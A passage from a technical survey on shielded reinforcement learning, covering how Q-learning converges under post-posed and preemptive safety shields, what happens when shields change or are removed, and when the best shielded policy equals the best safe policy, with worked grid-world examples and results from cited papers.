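With the original rewards all four rows would earn 7.2.

How large the punishment must be depends on how the program updates Q(x, a) after a punished proposal. Some programs treat the proposal as the end of the run, so Q(x, a) converges to the punishment itself. The punishment must then be lower than V†(x) for every pair x the agent can reach. If each step costs 1 point and γ = 0.99, V† can be as low as −100, so a punishment of −50 may be too mild. Other programs replace the reward with the punishment but keep the term γ max Q(x′, ·), where x′ is the pair the substitute led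 to. A punishment lower than the immediate reward of every possible substitute b is then enough, because it puts Q(x, a) below Q†(x, b) for at least one b, and so below V†(x). With a cost of 1 point per step, −2 is sufficient.

A punishment that is too large doesn't harm the limit, because the punished entry drops out of every maximum and passes nothing back to earlier states. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on recovery-based shielding, proves convergence for a related update. It defines an operator that assigns the value 0 to every blocked action, and Q-learning converges to the operator's unique fixed point. The proof allows for wrong judgements during learning about which actions are safe. Convergence doesn't guarantee a good greedy policy, though. In the example with negative rewards, the value 0 would lead to the same −4.5 as the executed-only update.

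In a 15 by 9 grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues found that the versions with penalties settled on a suboptimal path. They don't explain why, but penalties that are too mild would produce this result, and so would ending training before the Q-table had converged.

### Rankings and several updates per step

An agent that proposes a ranked list of actions instead of a single action has more control over the substitute, because the shield uses its own rule only if it would have to block the whole list. Under the exact shield, the list "edge, path" leads to the path and a reward of 8, whereas proposing only "edge" led to the detour and a reward of 5. Exploration also becomes more efficient, since a blocked first choice no longer wastes the step.

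Rankings fit into the post-posed MDP if we treat each whole ranking as one action. The three actions in s1 form 15 rankings of one, two or three entries. Each ranking executes a permitted action or a fixed mixture of permitted actions, so the equality proof holds without change. Programs usually still keep a table with one entry per action and rank the actions by these entries. The entry for the edge then depends on which actions tend to follow it in the ranking. It can be an average of 8s and 5s, but it does not exceed the path's 8 because the shield executes only permitted actions.

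Rankings also produce more updates per step. When the shield rejects a list of k actions, Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner update all k entries and the entry of the executed action. For example, with the coarse shield, the original rewards, a table of zeros and α = 0.5, the agent submits "edge, path", the shield rejects both and executes the detour, and the reward is 5. The received-reward update then raises all three entries to 2.5, whereas a single proposal would have changed only two of them. In the 15 by 9 grid world, only the agent with three-action rankings and no penalties found the optimal path.

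Tabular Q-learning needs no extra work to produce a complete ranking, because the table already orders all the actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a ranking in effect: when the shield rules out the preferred action, the program picks the best admissible one according to the Q-values, so the agent chooses exactly as a masked agent would.

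### Choosing the substitute by prediction

While the agent is learning, a poor substitute action matters little in the end, because the agent learns what each action it proposes leads to. After training, it can no longer learn this, and a shield that always substitutes the same action can trap it. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) study this case in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also builds a model of the environment and trains on simulated steps from it. They train an agent without a shield, then place it in a changed environment with a post-posed shield and no further training.

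At each step the shield checks whether the agent's greedy policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it does, the agent carries on. If not, the program makes a temporary copy of the Q-table for all states within N + 1 steps. It then draws random states and actions from that neighbourhood, replaces unsafe actions as the shield would, looks up the outcome in the model, and credits the outcome to the proposed action. This is the received-reward update, run in simulation. After a fixed number of updates, the agent picks its next action from the copy, occasionally choosing at random to escape loops, and the shield checks that action too. The agent executes only this one action before the check starts again.

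If the model is complete, the obstacles do not move, and N is large enough to cover everything the agent can reach, the simulated updates are Q-learning on the post-posed MDP, so the copy converges to that MDP's optimal values. A smaller N reduces computation, but convergence to those values is no longer guaranteed.

Jin and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds (6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells), with 50 points for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 per step. In one, new obstacles block the path the agent learned in training. In the other, a gate that was open in training stays closed until the third time step. The baseline shield replaces any unsafe action with "stop". Each figure is the number of steps taken divided by the smallest possible number, averaged over six starting cells.

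| Method | Blocked path | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q retrained in the new environment | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Shield that substitutes "stop" | never arrives | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

"Stop" is the worst substitute in the blocked-path world, because the agent stands in front of the obstacle and proposes the same move forever, but it is the best one at the gate, which opens soon. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this is luck and that a gate which opened much later would reverse the result. The retrained agent does badly at the gate, probably because it observes only its position, and a table indexed by position can't represent a gate that opens with time. Looking ahead takes longer, with the time per step in the blocked-path world rising from 1.150 seconds for N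 = 1 to 1.764 for N = 2, compared with 0.718 for retrained Dyna-Q.

The experiment covers only two hand-made worlds with a handful of starting cells, and the predictive shield's remaining excess of about 5% comes from its random actions. Still, the result shows how much a fixed substitute action can worsen the performance of an agent that no longer learns. In these worlds, predicting a single step ahead was enough to avoid that.

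### What happens when the shield is gone

Adding a shield after training can trap an agent, and removing one can make it unsafe. If the exact shield in the example replaces the edge with the path, both entries converge to 8 under the received-reward update. The agent may well propose the edge half the time, but it never falls while the shield is on. Without the shield, it steps onto the edge each time it proposes it, and falls one time in ten. The executed-only update is no safer, because the edge's entry does not reflect what happens when the agent steps onto the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training, whether the learner uses the received reward or a punishment.

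A strong enough punishment ought to be an exception. In the limit of tabular Q-learning, it pushes the value of every blocked action below that of the best permitted one, so the greedy policy proposes only permitted actions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, tested this idea with a neural network in 2022, training agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. At each crossing, the shield computed for each corridor the smallest probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps, and blocked corridors above a threshold. An "uninformed" shield only blocked actions, while an "informed" shield also gave the learner a reward of −100 for each action it blocked, so the agent was penalized without colliding.

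All agents trained for 270,000 steps with deep Q-learning. One set of agents received rewards that encouraged them to cut off the opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. The researchers then ran each finished policy for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without | Average reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
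| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Uninformed, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Informed, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four policies are about equally good, and chance could explain gaps of ten or twenty wins in 1,000 games. With the shield off, the agent that trained without one, and crashed during training, is clearly the best. The punishments recovered 78 of the 172 wins that separate the uninformed agent from the unshielded one. Agents that received a more cautious reward ranked in the same order, although with that reward the strict informed shield reduced collisions considerably.

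Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the punishment comes at the wrong moment. It follows an action that might lead to a collision several steps later, which may be harder for the network to learn from than the collision itself. Another likely reason is that a shielded agent never visits the states just before a crash, so the network's values there are guesses. A tabular agent trained with a strong punishment doesn't need those values, because it never reaches those states. An agent that uses a network can make a slightly wrong choice earlier and, without the shield, reach a state it has no experience of.

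The experiment covers one game and a small network, and it used a probabilistic shield, which allows some risk. More recent work has mostly kept the shield in place after training. Oh and colleagues state their optimality result only for a policy that runs through the same filter at deployment. In their tests, a simulated car learned to reach a goal or follow a circle, and the filter that checked each action by simulating ahead allowed no violations over five training runs per task. Returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. These results support keeping the filter but don't show what happens when it is removed.

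*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the shield can be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This is correct for an exact optimal policy of the preemptive shielded MDP, stored as one permitted action per state, as long as the environment does not change. But a Q-table trained under a post-posed shield with the received-reward update may be unsafe without the shield, because the edge and the path can both have a Q-value of 8 and only the shield distinguishes them.

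## When does the convergence guarantee fail?

The convergence proofs assume that the learner sees the shield state and stores its Q-values in a table, that the shield never changes, and that the agent keeps trying every permitted action. If one of these assumptions fails, the return may be lower, but the agent still obeys the safety rule because the shield does not use the Q-values when it blocks an action.

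### When the learner does not see the shield state

Alshiekh and colleagues tested one shield in a 9 by 9 grid world with bombs on four cells. The robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the shield has to count the steps the robot spends there. A robot that has just arrived on a bomb may stay, but one that was already there a step earlier must move off. A learner that observes only the robot's position has the same table entry for both situations.

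A variant of the invented example shows how this affects the learned values. In s0 the agent can again stop for a reward of 6 or go, but going now leads to a cell with a bomb. On the bomb, "stay" gives a reward of 1, and "leave" gives a reward of 5 and ends the run. The arrival counts as the first step, so the agent may stay once, and a post-posed shield replaces a second "stay" with "leave". Staying once and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Going is worth 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, which is less than 6, so the agent should stop.

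Now let the learner see only the position and use the received-reward update. The single entry q for "stay" gets two kinds of updates. On the first step the estimate is 1 + 0.9q, because the agent is still on the bomb afterwards. On the second step the shield makes it leave, and the estimate is 5. If w is the share of updates of the first kind, the entry settles where

q = w (1 + 0.9q) + (1 − w) · 5.

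The share w depends on how the agent explores. If it proposes "stay" with probability p at every step on the bomb, it does so on average p times per visit on the first step and p² times on the second, so w = 1/(1 + p) and q = (1 + 5p)/(0.1 + p).

| Probability of proposing "stay" | Learned value of "stay" | Learned value of "go" | Choice in s0 | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.75 | go | 4.95 |
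| 0.5 | 5.83 | 5.25 | stop | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.95 | stop | 6 |

An agent that rarely stays almost never reaches the shield's limit, so its entry moves towards 10, the value of collecting 1 per step forever. The last row is exactly 5.5 only by coincidence, because an estimate that is too high on the first step (5.95) cancels one that is lower on the second (5).

The general result is about thirty years old. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, study a learner that receives an observation X instead of the true state s. They assume that the exploring policy is fixed, that it gives every action a positive probability, and that it keeps returning to every state. Q-learning then converges with probability 1 to the solution of

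Q(X, a) = Σ P(s | X, a) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(X′ | s, a) · max Q(X′, b) ],

where P(s | X, a) is the long-run share of the time that the true state is s when the learner sees X and takes a. In an ordinary MDP these weights drop out and the limit does not depend on exploration. Here they stay in the equation. If the agent explores by mostly following its own table, the weights also move as the table moves, and the theorem no longer applies.

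The loss can be arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look alike and two actions. In each state, the right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves it where it is. An agent that can tell the states apart receives R at every step. An agent that cannot, and always takes the same action, can at best receive R once and then −R at every later step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, its return is −8, compared with 10 for the first agent.

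Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove convergence under even weaker conditions. The agent must try every observation-action pair infinitely often, and the step size at each pair must be 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of updates to that pair so far. For each pair, the long-run average cost and the long-run frequencies of the next observations must also converge. The proof splits the error in the Q-table into two parts. The first is a running average of the noise, which vanishes because the long-run averages converge, and the contraction shrinks the second.

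So convergence is easy to get, but ensuring that the limit is correct is harder. Majeed and Hutter prove in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* that Q-learning finds the true optimal values if and only if all the histories that the learner lumps together have the same optimal Q-value for each action. When this holds, how the agent explores does not matter as long as it keeps visiting every state-action pair. The bomb example violates this condition because "stay" is worth 5.5 on the first step and 5 on the second.

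A preemptive shield can hide the problem. Its mask excludes "stay" on the second step, so if the update takes its maximum over the permitted actions, the estimate for "stay" is always 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is correct. The problem returns if the rule allows three steps on the bomb. The mask covers only the actions permitted now, so it is the same on the first two steps, although the first leaves more time. With p = 0.1, the entry for "stay" then converges to 7.75, while the true values are 5.95 on the first step and 5.5 on the second.

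The obvious remedy is to give the learner the shield state, which the convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues requires. A post-posed shield can still work with a trained agent that does not see the shield state, but the convergence guarantee does not cover an agent that is still learning without it.

Even incomplete memory helps. Kara and Yüksel simulate a machine that is either working or broken. Being broken costs 1.5 per step and a repair costs 1, with γ = 0.7. Faults cluster, with probability 0.6 after a faulty step and 0.1 after a fault-free one, and a repair during a fault has no effect. A learner that sees only the machine's present condition learns to repair it whenever it is broken, at a discounted cost of about 1.66. A learner that also sees the previous condition learns to repair only if the machine was broken both times, which gives the fault a step to pass and lowers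 the cost to about 1.59. In the bomb example, remembering one previous position would remove the error entirely, because it shows whether the robot has just arrived.

For rules about single moments, such as "never fall", the learner can usually ignore the shield state. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, this holds only if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. Otherwise the shield enters what they call a paradise state, where it permits everything, and the same position can then have different permitted actions at different times.

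### When the shield changes during learning

If the shield changes without the learner being told, the current shield is also hidden state. The effect on the limit depends on how often the shield changes.

If the shield changes finitely many times, the theorem still holds. After the last change the agent runs ordinary Q-learning from its current table. The theorem allows any starting table, and the remaining step sizes still sum to infinity. Q-learning therefore converges to the values of the last shield, though it may do so slowly. Suppose the agent has updated "go" 1,000 times under the coarse shield, so that the entry is 4.5, and the engineer then installs the exact shield, under which "go" is worth 7.2. With step size 1/k the entry is a plain average of all estimates so far. Even if the agent has already learned that the path is worth 8, it needs 1,250 more tries before "go" passes the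 6 from stopping. An agent that explores in 5% of its runs, choosing between the two actions at random, tries "go" in one run in 40, so this takes about 50,000 runs.

A constant step size of 0.1 would need only eight tries. It quickly reduces the effect of old shields on the Q-values, but where rewards are random the Q-values never converge, as the classical conditions on step sizes imply.

The shield may also change infinitely often but increasingly rarely. Suppose a faulty mask returns at the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th update of each state-action pair, and so on. With step size 1/k, the step sizes of the faulty updates add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Each faulty update moves an entry by at most its step size times a bounded amount, so the total remaining disturbance shrinks to zero and the table converges to the values of the usual shield.

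If the shield keeps changing at a steady rate, Q-values generally converge to an average over the shields. Suppose the exact and the coarse shield take turns, and each governs half of the updates of "go". The Q-value of "go" then converges to 5.85, the mean of 7.2 and 4.5. This is less than the 6 earned by stopping, so the agent always stops, even though going would earn 7.2 whenever the exact shield is on. If the turns keep getting longer instead, the average never settles. For example, if each turn is twice as long as the last, the Q-value swings between 5.4 and 6.3 forever, and the agent keeps switching between going and stopping in s0.

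Let Q̄ be any fixed table, and suppose that applying the Bellman operator of any shield in use changes no entry of Q̄ by more than e. Each application of such an operator to the current table then multiplies its distance from Q̄ by at most γ and adds at most e, so in the long run the table cannot stay further than e/(1 − γ) from Q̄. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 10e, so it is useful only when e is small.

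Q-learning can still converge when the shield never stops changing. Majeed and Hutter use a proposition of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis that lets the update's operator vary from step to step, provided that every version contracts the Q-table towards the same fixed point with the same factor γ. Two shields meet this condition if they differ only in actions that are never best. For example, if a shield sometimes also blocks the detour, the maximum in s1 is still the path's value of 8, so no value changes.

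Something similar holds for a post-posed shield whose permitted set is constant but whose replacement rule keeps changing. This breaks the fixed-replacement condition, and the entry for the edge may keep moving between 5 and 8. The values of the permitted actions still converge, and no blocked entry can stay above the best permitted value, because every substitute is a permitted action. However, if the shield has replaced the edge with the path for a long time, their two entries are almost equal, and an agent that happens to propose the edge when the substitute changes to the detour gets 5.

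### A shield that learns together with the agent

The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, is designed to change during training. The engineer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent trains, the program counts the transitions and keeps a lower and an upper bound for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes it computes a new shield from these bounds. The shield permits an action if, in the worst case within the bounds, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action passes, it permits those whose probability of safety is within 0.01 of the best.

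If an action's risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, this pessimistic shield blocks it, whereas an optimistic one, which uses the lower bound, permits it. The pessimistic shield treats an action with little data like one known to be dangerous. If the agent obeys the shield, it never tries the action, so the bounds never narrow and the action stays blocked even if it is safe. The shield then stops changing and Q-learning converges, but to the optimum under a shield that depends on what the agent happened to try early on.

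The designers therefore let the agent bypass the shield when it explores. In 5% of its steps, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. This weakens the protection during training, so they describe safe training as competing directly with their other two goals, a safe final policy and a high reward.

The experiments used Q-learning (step size 0.1, γ = 0.9) in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states. An aircraft must avoid another plane, an ant must walk round a predator, a walker must reach goals among sinkholes, a traveller chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one, and a spacecraft visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Each of the 21 configurations ran 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The unshielded agent was generally less safe,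 even though it was penalised for violations.

At first there are no data, so almost every action looks unsafe and the fallback rule chooses the action. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, changes the shield greatly, and the learning curves show the reward dropping in three of the five environments before the agent adapts. Update frequency mattered a great deal, but the direction of its effect varied between environments. Each table cell gives the final policy's average reward and the share of its episodes that are unsafe.

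| Episodes between updates | Ant | Sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Frequent updates severely reduced the ant's reward but raised the reward of the walker among the sinkholes by more than a third. A likely reason is that an early shield is based on little data and keeps the agent on routes it already knows, which helps or hurts depending on whether those routes are good.

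When the agent could explore only permitted actions, it stopped trying new ones once the shield had accepted one route. This made no difference in some environments, but in the ant and spacecraft environments the agent missed better routes. More caution did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft environment, the pessimistic shield kept it on a mediocre route because that route was well measured and therefore looked safer than alternatives with wide bounds.

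No convergence theorem covers the Q-values here, because the step size is constant and the shield changes during training. If training continued forever and every transition kept occurring, the estimates would converge to the true probabilities, and the shield would eventually stop changing unless some action lay exactly on a threshold. The problem would then reduce to the simplest case above, but only because the agent keeps taking blocked actions.

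### When the agent stops visiting some states

The theorem guarantees the right value only for state-action pairs that the agent updates infinitely often, and a shield can make that impossible. For example, suppose the agent can drop from a left room into a right room, and the only way back is a narrow ledge. Without a shield, an agent that learns in one continuing run can wander between the rooms forever. If the shield blocks the ledge, the agent drops into the right room once and never returns. The values in the right room still converge, because they depend only on each other, but the values in the left room stop changing after the drop, even if they are wrong.

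Zhang's formal proof requires that every pair be reachable from every other, so it doesn't apply to this agent, even if it did before the shield was added. Restarting the agent in the left room at regular intervals solves the problem, which is one reason experiments with shields use separate episodes. The frozen values matter if the agent is later started in the left room or if someone removes the block on the ledge.

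Convergence can also fail if the agent quits exploring while its value estimate for a permitted action is still too low, because it then never corrects the estimate. Such underestimates are normal just after a shield becomes more permissive. The agent that learned under the coarse shield prefers to stop in s0, and without exploration it never discovers that the path is now open.

### When a neural network replaces the table

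Tables are impractical for large problems, so most applications use a function with adjustable weights, often a neural network, to compute Q-values from a description of the state. Each update changes the weights, which also changes the values of other states and actions. The contraction argument no longer applies, because it assumes that an update can move one entry towards its target without changing the rest.

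The mildest version of this is to give groups of states a common entry. In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, each state belongs to one or more clusters with fixed probabilities, and the program stores values only for the clusters. They prove that Q-learning still converges if the exploring policy is fixed and keeps visiting everything, and that the limit depends on that policy. A hidden shield state is the special case in which each cluster holds the situations that look the same to the learner. Convergence results also exist for some functions that are linear in their weights, under restrictive conditions, but there is no general guarantee. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it well known that learning of this kind sometimes diverges when it is off-policy, meaning that the agent learns the values of one policy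 while following another, as Q-learning does whenever it explores.

Q-learning can diverge on the invented example if two action values share a weight. Let the value of "go" in s0 be w and the value of the edge in s1 be 2w, while the other actions have their own entries. The exact preemptive shield blocks the edge, but the program wrongly takes the maximum over all actions, which was harmless with a table that starts at zero. The value of "go" first moves towards 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the edge's value rises twice as fast. Once w is above 4, the edge's 2w exceeds the path's 8, and the target for "go" becomes 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is larger than w. With α = 0.5, every update then multiplies w by 1.4, so ten updates multiply it by about 29. If the program leaves the blocked edge out of the maximum, w converges to 7.2.

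Removing the shield does not by itself prevent divergence. The agent can then try the edge, and each try pulls 2w towards the true value of 9. But if it tries the edge in fewer than one in five of its visits to s1, these corrections are too rare and w still grows without limit. With a table, any positive rate of trying the edge is enough for convergence.

In practice, deep Q-learning often works, with and without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a small network to steer a simulated car clockwise round a block, while the shield monitored which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the run. In the game Seaquest, where a submarine collects divers, the network's only input was the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of divers from the simulator.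 The submarine never broke the two rules about when to surface, and its score was about the same as without a shield. These runs provide evidence about the learned values from only two tasks.

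## When is the best shielded policy also the best safe policy?

Q-learning under a shield converges to the shielded optimum, the best return of any policy the shield permits. A safe policy that the shield blocks could have a higher return. In the example with the edge, Q-learning converges under both shields, but its return under the coarse one is 1.2 below the safe optimum. Better learning cannot close this gap, because it depends only on which policies the shield permits.

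For safety rules, the best shielded policy earns the same return as the best safe policy if the shield's model is exact and the rule tolerates no risk. For rules that require something to happen eventually, there is often no best policy to compare with.

### An exact model loses no safe policy

An abstraction is exact if it allows precisely those transitions that have positive probability in the real environment. It need not include the probabilities. A policy is safe if it breaks the rule with probability 0. W is the winning region, and each state includes the safety automaton's current state, which records the relevant history.

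A safe policy never takes an action that could lead out of W. The computation of W removes a state in round k when every action there could lead to an error or to a state removed in an earlier round. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the environment. Each action in such a state leads to an error or an earlier-removed state with probability at least p, so the agent reaches an error within k steps with probability at least pᵏ. This holds for every policy, including those that choose at random or use the whole past.

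Suppose a policy sometimes takes an action that could lead out of W. Because the abstraction is exact, that outcome has positive probability in reality, and from there the agent breaks the rule with probability at least pᵏ, so the policy is not safe. A safe policy therefore takes only actions whose outcomes all lie in W, and the shield permits all of these. Every permitted policy is also safe because the shield is correct. The permitted and safe policies are the same, so the shielded optimum equals the safe optimum.

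The proof needs each of its assumptions. If the abstraction includes an outcome that never happens, such as the fall from the path in the coarse abstraction, one of the factors in pᵏ is really 0. If the rule tolerates a small risk, a policy that leaves W may be acceptable. The agent must also start in W, because otherwise no safe policy exists.

### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) separates the two directions of this argument. It defines a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a random mixture of actions, and returns the choice to execute. Applying the shield at every step turns any policy into a policy, possibly the same one. The shield allows a policy if it leaves that policy unchanged.

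A policy is safe if its probability of reaching a bad state is at most some threshold. A shield has strong safety if it makes every policy safe, and strong permissiveness if it allows every safe policy. Heck and colleagues use these terms to restate the result of Alshiekh and colleagues that the classical shield has both properties at threshold 0. They also prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield has both.

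Strong permissiveness means that every safe policy is allowed. Strong safety means that every policy produced by shielding is safe. This includes every allowed policy, because shielding leaves allowed policies unchanged. The safe policies are therefore exactly the allowed ones, so the best shielded policy is also the best safe policy.

Either property alone is easy to get. A shield that never intervenes is strongly permissive, and one that permits only "stop" in s0 is strongly safe but limits the return to 6. The coarse shield is strongly safe but not strongly permissive, because it blocks the safe policy of going and then taking the path.

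The coarse shield is still minimally interfering in the sense of Alshiekh and colleagues, because the path is dangerous in some environment that fits the shield's abstraction. Strong permissiveness refers to the agent's actual environment, an MDP that Heck and colleagues assume the shield's designer knows completely. The two notions agree when the abstraction is exact.

A strongly permissive shield can still block most of the actions an agent would otherwise take. In one of Heck and colleagues' test environments, a 5 by 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit, an agent that optimized only for reward fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. The classical shield allowed 2% of that agent's actions.

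### The safety-filtering theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that the two optima are equal in environments that may have infinitely many states, such as those where a robot's position and speed are continuous. Their "safety-critical MDP" is an MDP with a set of failure states. The agent must maximise expected return among policies that avoid failure forever with probability 1. The counterpart of the winning region is the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent can remain forever. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in this set.

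A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every episode starts inside the safe set, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the filter, the transition probabilities and the reward function don't change over time. There are also technical conditions, such as the safe set being closed (containing its own boundary).

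The theorem has three parts:

1. During training, the agent never leaves the safe set, whatever actions the learner proposes.
2. Convergence carries over to the filtered MDP, as for post-posed shields with fixed substitutes.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe return.

The third part holds because blocked proposals never raise the maximum over actions, as with post-posed shields. The filtered MDP and the safety-critical MDP therefore have the same Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

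Oh and colleagues say the result holds for a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but their theorem requires a perfect one. The proof suggests that a weaker condition is enough. If a filter outputs only safe actions, the best safe return from a given start is still achievable as long as the filter passes the actions of one best safe policy in the states that this policy reaches, even if it blocks every other action. An engineer can rarely check this in advance, since the best safe policy is what the learner is supposed to find. They recommend using the most permissive filter available.

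The 2025 paper presents its optimality guarantee as the first of its kind, but *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) had already shown that, in finite games, learning within the most permissive winning strategy finds the best of all winning strategies. The 2015 result measures a strategy by its worst-case return against an opponent, whereas the 2025 theorem covers expected return in random environments and continuous state spaces.

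The paper's accompanying proof that no other policy is safe has a gap in continuous spaces, where a possible outcome can have probability 0. Suppose a robot can step onto a line, where it jumps to a random point at every step, and exactly one point leads to failure. The robot hits that point with probability 0, so it could jump forever without failing. The filter still keeps it off the line because the paper's definition counts that point as a possible outcome. The theorem still holds because the paper defines the best safe return using the actions the filter considers safe. With finitely many states, this problem can't occur because every possible outcome has probability at least p.

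### Which optimum the filter reaches

Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent", but their comparison is between the filtered agent and the best safe policy. In the example, the exact shield is a perfect filter and reaches the safe optimum, which is still 0.9 below the unshielded optimum. Every method that keeps the rule "never fall" loses this return. The theorem shows that enforcing a rule with a perfect filter causes no further loss.

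Their experiments do not measure how much return is lost by following the rule either. In two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, a simulated car had to reach a goal among four pillars or drive quickly along a circle, both inside a square wall. Each method trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The filter that had no violations simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. Another filter, which needed less computation, used a learned estimate of danger. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline had.

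One baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, with no constraint except that a violation ended the episode. The other was constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected amount of violation. On the goal task, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as soft actor-critic. Constrained policy optimization earned much less within the training budget and needed further training to catch up. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter earned clearly more than all the others.

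A filter cannot raise the best attainable return, so the unfiltered learners must not have found the best behaviour. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much return is lost to safety. Episodes ended at a violation, which took away all later reward, so soft actor-critic was already penalised for unsafe driving. In both tasks, the most rewarding behaviour is also nearly safe. The circle lies inside the wall, and Oh and colleagues note that the shortest path to the goal often avoids the pillars anyway. A task where the best route runs along an edge would show a gap in return.

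Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The simulating filter blocks every action from which its own fallback policy fails to stop the car in time, even if a better fallback would succeed. The fallback came from 2 million training steps in the simulator, 20 times the number allotted to the goal task, and the violation counts do not include those steps.

### Rules that something must eventually happen

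The equality of the two optima depends on a violation showing in finite time. Consider the cell with the bomb again, where staying pays 1 per step, leaving pays 5 and ends the run, and γ = 0.9. Replace the limit of two steps with the rule that the agent must leave eventually. An agent that stays n times and then leaves earns

1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.9ⁿ · 5 = 10 − 5 · 0.9ⁿ.

The return is 5 for leaving at once, 8.26 for leaving after ten stays and 9.97 after fifty. Staying forever would earn 10, but it breaks the rule. For every policy that keeps the rule, another that also keeps it earns more, so there is no best one, and their returns can get arbitrarily close to 10 without reaching it.

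There is also no most permissive shield. A shield that always permits "stay" lets the agent stay forever, which breaks the rule. A shield that blocks "stay" after n stays also blocks the policy that stays once more and then leaves, which satisfies the rule, so a shield with a later cut-off is always more permissive. The proof for safety rules fails here because no finite number of stays makes leaving impossible. The agent therefore never exits the winning region, and a shield that only keeps it there blocks nothing.

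Allowing random choices does not help. An agent that leaves with probability 1% at each step satisfies the rule with probability 1 and earns 9.54. Lowering the probability to 0.1% raises this to 9.95, and again no leaving probability is best.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, studied the problem for parity games, which are two-player games on graphs that can express rules about what happens infinitely often. They showed that some games have no winning strategy that includes the behaviours of all winning strategies. However, there is always a permissive strategy, which includes the behaviours of all memoryless winning strategies, those that depend only on the present state. On the bomb cell, the only deterministic memoryless winning strategy is to leave at once. A shield that permits nothing else is permissive in this sense, and the agent earns 5 under it,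 half of the upper limit.

Wen and colleagues call a strategy maximally permissive if it includes all winning strategies. Such a strategy exists for every safety rule. They also report a more precise result by Ehlers and Finkbeiner, that a maximally permissive strategy exists exactly when the rule is equivalent to a safety rule in the game being played. For example, if the exit closes for good after 100 steps, "leave eventually" means "leave within 100 steps", so an exact shield rules out no winning strategy.

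Another approach describes the permitted behaviour by conditions on the whole infinite run, which *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) calls a strategy template. For safety rules, the template only forbids moves out of the winning region. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) defines a template as a set of strategies, which may be infinite, and calls it maximally permissive if it contains every winning strategy. Such a set can exist where no shield does, because membership may depend on the whole run. But no single action violates a condition like "leave at some point", so the condition doesn't give a shield any particular action to block.

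### Learning inside a permissive strategy

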